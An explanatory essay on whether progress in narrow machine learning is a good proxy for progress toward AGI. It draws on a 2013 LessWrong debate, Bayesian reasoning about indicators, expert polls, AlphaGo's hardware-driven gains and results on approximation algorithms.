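# Is progress in narrow machine learning a good proxy for progress toward artificial general intelligence?

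## The question and the 2013 exchange that posed it

Is progress in narrow machine learning a good proxy for progress toward artificial general intelligence? Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people on most cognitive tasks, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Researchers disagree about whether any existing system qualifies, and they have no agreed way to measure the remaining distance. They do have a long record of results on particular tasks, such as recognising speech, translating a sentence or winning at chess. A proxy is a quantity people can measure and use to estimate one they cannot. Forecasters often treat these results as a proxy for progress toward AGI, so any error in that inference affects their forecasts.

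Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, whereas in older methods a person wrote out the rules. Many of its best-known products are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from many simple units. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to what the developers want. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people.

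A narrow system is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. A chess program is the usual example. Narrow progress means better results on one task or benchmark, or a method developed to get them. Including methods matters because researchers can apply a method to problems its inventors never considered, even when the program itself cannot handle them.

Two kinds of training come up often in the current debate. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next fragment of text across a very large and varied collection of writing, and the network acquires a wide range of abilities in the process. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task and receives a score for the outcome, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

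### The thread under the tiling-agents post

The question came up almost in passing in June 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the safety of advanced AI. He had posted *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* to announce a draft paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff.

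The paper was about AI that modifies itself, not about benchmarks. An AI that rewrites its own code or builds a successor needs assurance that the result will keep the same goals. If it accepts a successor only with a proof of this, it runs into a difficulty related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It cannot in general prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true, so it has no straightforward way to approve a successor that uses the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle and offered partial ways round it. Yudkowsky conceded that the setup was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended studying it by analogy with chess. He argued that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly even with infinite computing power is confused about the game, and has no hope of building a player with limited power.

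Jonah Sinick, who was working for MIRI on how past predictions had fared, doubted that the paper's model was relevant to any AI that people would actually build. He wrote that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that reweights its rules of thumb according to which ones win games. If there were, say, 10^10 models of similar probability, work on any one of them would be very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky thought the same argument would imply that sixty years of AI research could not have produced anything useful, when in fact ideas carry over between programs even though every new program is unique.

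Sinick replied that experiment makes the difference. The engineers of the first bridges faced trillions of combinations of design and material, but finding that one material was too weak for any design ruled out a great many of them at once. He expected AGI to develop the same way, and he thought people could say little about its form until experiments had narrowed the search. On this view, narrow work contributes to AGI because most of the experiments happen there, but a forecaster can learn very little from any one result.

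Yudkowsky then asked whether Sinick believed that AI had made no progress in sixty years. Sinick did not, and he listed chess programs, search auto-completion, automated translation, driverless cars and speech recognition. But his impression was that this work had "only made a small dent in the problem of general artificial intelligence". He relied on conversations with three graduate students in machine learning at different elite universities and on the opinion of Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT. He added that very few of the scientists he knew believed that a promising research agenda for AGI existed, though he admitted that few of them had expertise in the subject. Such testimony is weak evidence for a claim about where a whole field will lead, but Sinick fairly reported what many informed people thought at the time.

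A commenter who suspected they were one of the three students then joined the thread. The commenter wrote that "zero progress" was too strong, but that most machine-learning research was neither relevant to AGI nor intended to be. They had talked to both Sinick and Yudkowsky and believed that nobody really disagreed on this point. Yudkowsky agreed about the typical paper, but added that a tiny fraction of relevant papers would be enough.

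Both remarks can be true, but together they make a proxy hard to use. If one paper in a thousand accounts for the progress, the field as a whole moves toward AGI, but a gain picked at random is almost worthless as evidence of that. A forecaster would have to know which papers count. Someone in the thread asked Yudkowsky to name some. Elsewhere in the discussion, he cited *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Judea Pearl's 1988 book on networks of probabilities, as obvious conceptual progress, and nobody would have found that book by watching benchmark scores.

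The claim at issue came from another commenter, whom the student addressed as a complexity theorist (someone who studies how much computation different problems require). This commenter disagreed with the student's verdict and wrote that "relatively narrow progress on learning is likely to be relevant to AGI". The commenter found it plausible that machine learning was not much more relevant than optimisation, learning theory, type theory or perhaps a dozen other fields, but not very plausible that machine learning was failing to bring AGI closer in expectation.

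Optimisation is the study of how to find the best answer to a precisely stated problem. Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a learner will do well on cases it has not seen, and how much data it needs to do so. Type theory is a branch of logic in which every expression has a type, and several proof-checking programs are based on it.

Sinick answered that computers had so far matched people at impressive tasks through some mixture of brute-force computation and algorithms that humans had devised for each task, neither of which seemed to him to resemble human inference. He compared the state of AI to proving deep theorems one at a time. The proof of one might reveal structures that help with another, but an algorithm that could prove them all would be a different kind of achievement. The complexity theorist was not persuaded by the contrast, since people also choose a problem and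 then design algorithms for it. The two then argued about how well methods for one hard constraint problem work on others. Sinick also asked whether it was plausible that the first AGI would come from filling in the implementation details of then-current research on neural networks or statistical inference.

His considered view was milder than the phrase "small dent" suggests. He was highly confident that some recent advances in narrow AI would contribute, directly or indirectly, to AGI if anyone ever built it. He denied only that people could necessarily foresee how those advances would contribute, and that any known research programme had a reasonable chance of success.

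### Relevance and parity

The complexity theorist's comment makes two claims. The relevance claim is that progress in narrow machine learning brings AGI closer on average. The parity claim is that it does so about as much as comparable progress in a dozen or so other fields. The commenter was more confident in the relevance claim, finding it hard to believe that it was false, and considered the parity claim only plausible.

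A little notation shows how far apart they are. Write r(ML) for the expected reduction in the distance to AGI from some fixed amount of progress in machine learning, and r(f) for the same quantity in another field f. Relevance requires only that r(ML) be greater than zero. Parity requires that r(ML) be close to r(f) for many choices of f. Someone who thinks that ever larger neural networks are nearly the whole story will accept relevance and reject parity. Someone who thinks that every one of these fields is equally remote from general intelligence can accept parity and reject relevance, since a dozen zeros are equal. (Strictly, the commenter wrote only that machine learning might be not much more relevant than the rest, which leaves room for some other field to matter more.)

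The relevance claim is also weaker than it may look. "In expectation" means averaged over the ways that things might turn out, so a line of research can count as relevant even if it will most likely come to nothing. Sinick's considered view almost grants this claim. He and the complexity theorist seem to have disagreed about how large the contribution was and whether anyone could see it in advance. Both questions matter to a forecaster, because narrow progress is not much help in measuring progress toward AGI if the size of its contribution is unknown and changing.

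Parity matters for a different reason. If machine learning is one of a dozen fields that contribute about equally, a forecaster who follows only its benchmarks could miss a decisive advance in another field or mistake a busy year in machine learning for a general advance. If machine learning contributes far more than the others, its benchmarks cover most of the relevant progress.

The answers mattered in practice even in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, reported in the thread that he had asked Aaronson about his doubts that anyone could usefully work on AI safety so early. Those doubts followed from Aaronson's view that AI was probably centuries away. Aaronson replied that if he had given any significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly have been different.

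### From narrow systems to narrow training

The argument continued in person on 27 October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three outsiders to discuss the institute's strategy. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published, they were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics there. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (a kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that nonetheless works). If so, narrow systems would be components of the general one, and progress on them would be highly relevant. Sinick had also supposed, in June, that the first AGI would consist of many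 interacting specialised modules, on the model of the human mind. This is slightly at odds with his low estimate of what narrow research had achieved, unless he thought that researchers were building the wrong modules.

Amodei then proposed a case in which a company, probably Google and perhaps within ten or twenty years, builds a visual system about as capable as the human cortex. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether it would work as the brain does. He thought it very plausible that most of the cortex does more or less the same thing throughout. If so, a system that achieved vision in the human way would probably generalise to much else. There would be no such reason to expect this of a system that achieved vision in some other way. Amodei answered that in practice nobody would know how close the method was to the human one until they tried it on other things. Two systems with identical scores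 on a vision benchmark could therefore be very different evidence about AGI, and a forecaster could not tell which was which from the scores alone.

In 2013 nearly all learning systems were narrow, so everyone in these exchanges could assume that a learning system was a narrow one. A speech recogniser learned from recordings and a translation program learned from pairs of sentences, and neither could do the other's task. The question about narrow progress was whether these separate programs, or the methods behind them, would ever lead to a general system.

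Today's leading models have a broad range of abilities after pretraining, such as translating, writing software and answering questions about medicine. Their developers then often train them further in chosen skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. The word "narrow" now mostly describes a benchmark or a stretch of training, and only occasionally a whole system. In 2013, forecasters had to reason from many specialized systems to a general one that nobody had built. Now they see a fairly general system improve on one exercise and have to judge whether it has improved at anything else, since the gain might come from broader ability or only from practice on similar exercises.

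Patel himself takes the drilling as a reason to doubt that AGI is near. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, the drilling is pointless, and if they will not, AGI is not imminent. But he leaves out the possibility that practice on many separate skills makes a model quicker to pick up new ones. That would need to be tested by experiment.

Sinick's sharper question now has at least a partial answer. The leading general-purpose models are neural networks, so they descend from one of the two research programmes he named. This supports the relevance claim, though one can still dispute whether "implementation details" fairly describes what researchers added after 2013, or whether these models are a step toward AGI at all. The parity claim has also become easier to examine, because in 2013 it concerned a machine that nobody could describe, whereas researchers can now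 examine what optimisation, learning theory or type theory contributed to existing models. That evidence cannot settle the claim on its own, because if today's models still lack something that general intelligence requires, a field that has contributed very little so far may eventually supply it.

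## What makes progress in one field a proxy for progress toward AGI

Even a complete account of what each field gave to today's models would not tell a forecaster whether progress in a field is a good proxy for progress toward AGI. In 2013 the complexity theorist claimed that narrow research on learning brings AGI closer, which is a claim about causes. A forecaster wants an indicator, something that behaves differently when AGI is near than when it is far off, whether or not it helps cause AGI. Many things that do bring AGI closer are poor indicators of how near it is.

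### Causes and indicators

A field can be essential to AGI and still be a poor proxy for progress toward it, if the field's own progress does not vary with how far away AGI is. Linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), is an example. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, and nobody could have built today's models without linear algebra. But mathematicians had worked out the parts that neural networks need long before anyone could train a large one, so a forecaster who had followed the field since then would have learned almost nothing about progress toward AGI.

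Conversely, cheaper computing can improve two things at once, so that they rise together even if neither helps the other. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance. Ten times as much computing was associated with three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree better and chess programs that were 242 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating of playing strength, and a player who is 242 points ahead can expect to take about four-fifths of the points in a match.) *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also concludes that Moore's law, the long trend toward denser and cheaper computer chips, has been the dominant driver of progress in AI,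 though it stresses the role of human research effort too.

The accuracy of weather forecasts might be a passable indicator of progress in AI as long as cheaper computing drives both. But if a weather service improved its forecasts by launching more satellites, the indicator would rise without AGI being any nearer. It is safer to track the cost of computing directly. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) recommended that any model of AI progress treat hardware as a separate variable, partly because faster machines also let researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner.

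The percentages from Thompson and colleagues probably overstate the role of computing. Algorithms improved over the same decades as chips, so a statistical fit can attribute some of the algorithms' effect to the chips. In chess, the fit leaves only 12 per cent for everything other than computing. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997.

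### Four tests of a proxy

A good proxy for progress toward AGI should tend to rise when AGI gets closer and stall when that progress stalls. Progress in linear algebra fails this test, and progress in weather forecasting passes it only while a common cause drives both forecasting and progress toward AGI.

Forecasters also need to know how much closer each additional point on the measure brings AGI. *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. People usually discuss only the boat's speed, but the width of the ocean matters just as much. The contribution of each point can also change over time or differ from one gain to the next. Brundage pointed out that having one system that handles language well and another that handles perception well doesn't mean anyone can combine the two abilities in a single system. Adding up the gains in ten separate subfields may therefore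 overstate progress toward AGI.

Writing for MIRI in May 2013, Luke Muehlhauser set a stricter standard. He wanted a measure that progressed regularly enough to extrapolate, and on which some level of performance would robustly imply that AGI had arrived. He knew of no such measure. Chess ratings met the first condition. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human champion, and only one of the 43 whose answers survive named 1997, the year it happened. People who simply extended the ratings trend got almost exactly the right year. But chess ratings failed the second condition, because the program that beat the champion did not have general intelligence, so they were a bad proxy for progress toward AGI.

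To be useful, a proxy must also move early enough for someone to act on it. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested defining human-level AI as a machine that can match the median worker in 95 per cent of occupations, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The share of occupations in which machines meet this standard would have a very clear relationship to AGI, since the definition sets the threshold. But the share might stay low for decades and then climb within a few years. Muehlhauser also expected that by the time a machine reached human level in the last required occupation, it would be vastly better than people in many of the others.

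Finally, a proxy has to remain informative after people start trying to improve it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials use it for control, and Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target. If investors judge an AI company by one benchmark, the company can train its models on similar problems and raise the score without improving much else. Brundage's paper partly addresses this by counting a result as greater progress the less human tuning it took. His example was DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned a wide range of Atari video games without anyone adjusting its settings for each game.

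### Three readings of "more relevant"

The parity claim compares the relevance of different fields, but the previous section used the notation r(f) without specifying what "a fixed amount of progress" in a field means. It could mean one paper picked at random, the work of one additional researcher, or everything the field produces in a year. These invented figures, in units of distance to AGI, show that the choice can reverse the ranking of fields.

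| Invented field | Papers a year | Average per paper | One additional researcher | Whole field in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and crowded | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 100 |
| Small and mature | 50 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Small and new | 20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The crowded field contributes by far the most in total, but a newcomer adds little because somebody else would soon have found most of the same things. An additional researcher would contribute the most in the new field, which has produced almost nothing so far, because nobody else there is doing the same work.

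Several people in the 2013 thread may have been discussing different questions for this reason. The graduate student who called most machine-learning research irrelevant was talking about the typical paper. The complexity theorist wrote about progress on learning, which sounds more like the total contribution of the research. MIRI had to decide what its own few staff should work on, so the contribution of an additional researcher mattered most. A forecaster will usually care about the total, but a large total only shows that the research helps bring about AGI, which doesn't by itself make progress in the field a good proxy for progress toward AGI.

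### How far a result should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between a cause and an indicator exact. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. She thinks that fast progress on narrow machine-learning tasks over the next few years has probability 0.9 if AGI is that near and 0.6 if it is not. The numbers are invented. If progress does turn out to be fast, her new estimate is

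(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27 per cent.

Suppose she instead watches solvers, which are programs that find a valid answer, or the best one, to a precisely stated problem such as drawing up a timetable. She gives fast solver progress a probability of 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.75 if it is not, since industry will pay for better timetables either way. If solvers then improve quickly, her estimate becomes 0.16 / 0.76, or about 21 per cent. The result would be the same even if solvers were essential to AGI, because she expected them to improve in any case.

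How much a result should change the estimate depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for narrow learning and about 1.07 for solvers. It doesn't depend on how impressive the result is. If a surprising result had a probability of 0.01 whether AGI was near or far, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. A dull result would raise it to about 43 per cent if its probability was 0.6 with AGI near and 0.2 with AGI far.

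Slow progress is also evidence. On the same figures, slow narrow progress has probability 0.1 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it is not, so observing it would cut the forecaster's estimate that AGI is near to about 6 per cent. She would learn more from slow progress than from fast progress, because she expected fast progress whether or not AGI is near. If cheaper computing explains why both learning systems and solvers improved, she cannot multiply the two ratios as though they were independent evidence, because that would count one cause twice.

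AGI doesn't exist yet, so forecasters can't estimate these probabilities from past frequencies and must argue for them. Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, has in effect argued for a ratio close to one. He told The Blaze that he left graduate school for Silicon Valley because the AI demonstrations of 1983 had convinced him that human-level AI was near. He later concluded that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. If so, some dramatic demonstration is about as likely when AGI is far off as when it is close. But this argument treats all dramatic demonstrations as the same event. A system that writes working software on request may have a very different ratio from one that sorts toy blocks, even if both amazed journalists at the time.

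### Hanson's poll of the subfields

Hanson preferred to ask experts how far their own subfields had come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes returning in 2012 to a conference on probability in AI after two decades away. He guessed that his old area had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked researchers he met elsewhere the same question. He told them to judge the field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes.

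The answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5 per cent for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20 per cent for natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), and Wendy Hall said less than 1 per cent for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that obey a set of rules, had already passed human ability twenty years before. Hanson thought that 5 to 10 per cent was typical and concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. For example, a field that covered 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years would need another 380 years to cover the rest at the same rate.

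The method gives very different estimates depending on who is surveyed. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, applied it to Hanson's roughly fifteen experts and to 107 machine-learning researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016. Counting from 2020, the median wait for human-level AI was 372 years in Hanson's sample and 36 in the 2016 survey. Experience explains part of the gap. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight researchers with at least twenty years in their field implied a wait of 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten implied 24. Hanson's sample was also not chosen systematically, and Muehlhauser described it as the people Hanson happened to ask.

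In the 2016 survey, answers from researchers who named machine learning as a whole as their field implied 32 years to human-level performance, while answers from those who named a narrower subfield implied 44. If human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in its subfields, it should not arrive before they do. The respondents were probably not using a common scale to measure progress, and without one there is no stable way to convert progress in one field into progress toward AGI.

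Even perfect answers about subfields would not have determined that rate. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but conceded that people might recognise AGI after only a few subfields had reached it, and that some subfields important to AGI might not exist yet. Hanson's sensible rule against changing the boundaries of subfields made the second problem worse, because it excluded any line of research that nobody had recognised twenty years earlier. The poll does well only at avoiding Goodhart's law, since no laboratory was trying to raise its score.

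Extending the trend for 372 years also assumes that inputs keep growing at the same rate. Thompson and colleagues found that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power, which averaged 38 per cent a year in chess programs. At that rate, computing power would grow by a factor of about 10^52 in that time. Human-level AI is unlikely to need anything like that much. More likely, researchers' impressions of how far they had come did not rise in proportion to their fields' actual gains.

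Language has been the clearest test since then. Cardie's 20 per cent, extended in a straight line from 2013, put human-level language processing eighty years away and allowed about 13 percentage points of further progress by 2026. Today's models may not have covered the entire distance, but they have surely covered far more than that. In the discussion under Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano revisited Mitchell's 5 per cent. He gave an OpenAI model ten letter-string puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used to study analogy, and it got nine right. Ten puzzles are a small test, and letter strings are only a small part of analogical reasoning, but the result is hard to reconcile with the centuries of remaining work that 5 per cent would imply.

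These events count against Hanson's extrapolation more than against the experts, who had only described the past. The experts' answers about acceleration have held up better. In the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later extended), nobody who answered in 2012 reported any acceleration, but both researchers who answered in 2016 reported some. The sample is tiny, but those answers reflected a change that mostly didn't show up in the percentages.

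### AlphaGo's playing strength

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called the result a large and sudden jump in strength, and some commentators said experts had not expected such a win for another decade. AlphaGo's rating was far more precise than any figure in Hanson's poll.

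Just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that people should adjust the program's rating for hardware before reading much into it. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which suit neural network arithmetic. No earlier Go program on record had used as much hardware. In DeepMind's own tests, changes in hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. With a single graphics processor, it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Brundage could not compare the programs on equal hardware, so he concluded only that the improvement in the algorithm was probably real and much smaller than the headline rating suggested.

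He made a similar correction for data, since AlphaGo had trained on a large collection of games from an online Go server. He also corrected for effort, since 15 to 20 people had worked on the program, several of them with deep knowledge of Go, while its rivals had teams of one or two. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, because when a rich company focuses on one game, the rating rises faster than the field as a whole advances. AlphaGo's success was also less surprising than it seemed, because the trend in computer Go had predicted it well, as the trend in computer chess had done for that game. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the Go trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by only one year.

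Brundage also said in advance what would change his mind. A win over Lee, he said, should raise confidence that deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) improves with more hardware. Confidence that such methods are general should also rise if a program reached similar strength purely by playing against itself, or if the same kind of networks mastered other games. AlphaGo beat Lee that month. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from self-play alone, so all of his conditions were met within two years.

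However, he had also distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from general methods for building general ones, and warned that progress on the former need not bring much progress on the latter. That warning held up. AlphaZero's method was general, but each network it trained played a single game. The broad systems that followed came from pretraining on text. Reinforcement learning later became a standard part of training those systems too, so AlphaGo's line of research arguably helped cause today's models, but nobody could have used AlphaGo's Go rating to predict when they would arrive.

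### When a task turns out to be easier than it looked

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Anyone who shared his view could take AlphaGo's success to mean either that AI had advanced much faster than expected or that Go needed less intelligence than they had thought. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that chess needed less intelligence than people had thought. Only people had been known to play chess, and people are generally intelligent, so a good chess program seemed to require general intelligence. Programmers then found a method that had little to do with general intelligence, and the difference between chess and the larger problem became clear only in hindsight.

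Because of this objection, a careful forecaster should have used a lower likelihood ratio for such results beforehand, though they still count as evidence. Suppose again that she starts at 20 per cent, and that she gives a machine chess champion a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is not. A champion would then raise her estimate to 69 per cent. But suppose she had also allowed a 50 per cent chance that chess has a shortcut, which would make the probability of a champion 0.9 whether or not AGI is near. The 0.1 then becomes 0.5, and a champion raises her estimate only to 31 per cent. If she then looks inside the program and finds the shortcut, she should return to 20 per cent.

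*The AI Progress Paradox* extends the argument to large language models, which pass exams that until recently seemed to demand real understanding. The comparison with chess machines is weaker here. Programmers built those machines to play chess, but nobody built a language model to pass one biology exam, and the same model also does well in other subjects. The model could still be using a shortcut, such as having read very similar questions, but the shortcut would have to work across all those subjects. A sceptic who applies the objection to every success also cannot then cite today's failures as evidence that AGI is far off, because if solving a task shows only that it was easy, failing at one may show only that it was hard in some special way.

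## The argument that narrow learning research leads toward general intelligence

If every success on a narrow task came from a shortcut that works nowhere else, narrow research would bring AGI no nearer, however many tasks it conquered. The case for its relevance therefore depends on the methods behind the results. Nobody in the 2013 thread set that case out in full, but it needs three premises:

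1. Most of the methods that researchers find on narrow tasks are not specific to those tasks.
2. Developers will build a general system out of methods of this kind.
3. More narrow research therefore brings AGI nearer in expectation.

The last premise needs its own support, even though it seems to follow from the other two. The methods a general system requires might already exist, or work on narrow tasks might draw people and money away from better ideas.

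### Whether an algorithm can move between problems

Sinick objected to the idea that methods carry over, drawing on the study of algorithms. Many practical problems, such as planning the shortest delivery route, are NP-hard. An efficient method for any one of them would yield efficient methods for thousands of others, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Researchers instead use methods that succeed on most cases or that find an answer close to the best one. Sinick wrote that nobody could carry such a method from one problem to another and keep it fast, so researchers had to deal with each problem separately. He suspected that narrow AI also needed a separate method for each task, while people had some method that worked across tasks.

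He was partly right. Engineers routinely rewrite one hard problem as another, pass it to a solver and translate the answer back. But the translation is only reliable for exact answers. A nearly correct answer to the rewritten problem may translate into a useless delivery route, so a good approximation method for one problem doesn't necessarily give a good one for another.

The complexity theorist answered with a result about constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, each variable takes one of a few values, each constraint involves only a few variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups and separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Each pupil is a variable with two values, and each quarrel is a constraint. Assigning each pupil by coin toss separates half the pairs on average.

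In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson did much better with semidefinite programming. Their method gives each pupil an arrow of length one in a space of many dimensions, then turns the arrows so that those of quarrelling pupils point as far apart as possible. A quarrelling pair with arrows v and w adds (1 − v·w)/2 to the score, an amount that is 1 when the arrows point in opposite directions and 0 when they coincide. Computers can find the best arrangement of arrows efficiently, and doing so is much easier than finding the best groups. The method then cuts the space in half at random, through the arrows' starting point, and pupils whose arrows fall on the same side form a group.

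This last step, which researchers call rounding, loses some of the score. Two arrows 134 degrees apart add 0.85 to the score, but a random cut separates them with a probability of only 134/180, or 0.74. The ratio of that probability to the score is about 0.878, and it is no lower at any other angle. On average, the method therefore separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best possible division.

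For years researchers designed a new rounding step for each constraint problem, much as Sinick supposed. Raghavendra (2008), in *Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?*, gave a single procedure for all of them. It projects the arrows onto a fixed number of random directions, uses a polynomial to turn the projections into values, and searches the possible polynomials for the best one. He also proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio on any of these problems. The conjecture is about systems of equations of the form x − y = c, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the equations can be true together from systems in which almost none can.

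Nobody has proved the conjecture, and without it Raghavendra's guarantee covered only constraints on two variables. A year later, Raghavendra and Steurer removed that restriction in *How to Round Any CSP*. Their procedure does at least as well as the best known algorithm for every problem in the class, whether or not the conjecture is true. It merges variables whose arrows nearly coincide until a fixed number of clusters is left, then tries every assignment of values to the clusters.

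So Sinick was wrong that researchers always have to treat such problems one at a time. But the class leaves out problems with rules that a solution may never break, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match. When all the constraints can be satisfied at once, semidefinite programming is not always the best method, according to *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024), and *Optimal Inapproximability of Generalized Linear Equations over a Finite Group* (2026) calls the search for the best algorithms "wide open". The universal procedure is also impractical, because the running time that Raghavendra and Steurer guarantee includes a factor of the form exp(exp(n)), where n grows with the accuracy required. With n at just 10, that factor has more than 9,500 digits.

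Sinick gave a better answer than any of these, which was that general intelligence can construct algorithms across domains, and a person had constructed this one. The complexity theorist thought that anyone who dismissed constraint satisfaction as just another narrow task could keep dismissing results the same way, up to human intelligence and beyond. Both points seem fair. The example shows that separate tricks can turn out to be a single method, but not that they usually do. A theorem about worst cases is also weak evidence about learning.

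Learning methods are easier to adapt to new tasks, because developers can often change the task by changing the data. The graduate student in the thread mentioned an office-mate who was building a program to interpret the meaning of sentences and had never taken a linguistics class. He was following people who did know linguistics, and he had to tune his methods for the task, but the methods were fairly general.

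### First steps

Even a method that works on many tasks may have no place in a general system. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the belief that AI had been "inching along a continuum" since the earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does gain height, but it can't reach the moon by climbing trees, and skill at climbing doesn't help with building a rocket.

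Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, listed this argument first among four fallacies that lead researchers to expect too much. The history of expert systems supports her. Companies invested in these systems in the 1980s, but the systems applied rules written by specialists and failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that nobody had written down. In her view, neural networks had a similar weakness, since they often reached correct answers through accidental regularities in the training data. She also criticized researchers for naming benchmarks after the abilities they hoped to test, because a program could outscore people on a "reading comprehension" dataset and still be far from comprehending what it read.

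Mitchell mentions three systems that people had hailed as first steps toward general intelligence: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue and Watson contributed almost nothing to later general-purpose models, but GPT-3 has the same basic design and the same kind of pretraining as the ones that followed it. A reader who dismissed all three in 2021 would have been wrong about GPT-3. Its breadth was already visible then, since it could translate, do simple arithmetic and answer questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

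None of this refutes Dreyfus, who could reply that the field has only climbed a very tall tree. But his brother's analogy assumes that current methods can't get very far, which is the point in dispute. Pretraining on text has already gone much further than most critics expected.

Many researchers still doubt that current approaches will lead to AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025) published a panel report on the future of the field, with a survey of 475 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76 per cent of them thought scaling up large language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, but the survey question covered current AI approaches in general. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving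 AGI*, 67 per cent of the respondents were academics, so the people who train the largest models were probably a small minority.

The survey is evidence against the idea that scaling up current methods will be enough to produce general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the premise that a general system will come from methods found in narrow research. A respondent could expect scaling to fail because a method is missing, and still expect a researcher to find that method while working on robot hands or video.

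Yann LeCun, who built some of the first neural networks to read handwriting, argues that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting in the physical world. He wants networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen next. This approach is still machine learning, and researchers test early versions on narrow tasks such as recognising actions in short clips. If LeCun is right, progress on language benchmarks is a poor proxy for progress toward AGI, but narrow learning research as a whole may still lead there.

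*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for this view. Sutton reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but simpler methods that could use far more computing power eventually overtook those programs. The methods that kept improving were search and learning, which aren't specific to any one subject. If the pattern holds, competition on narrow tasks will in the long run favor the kind of method that a general system could use.

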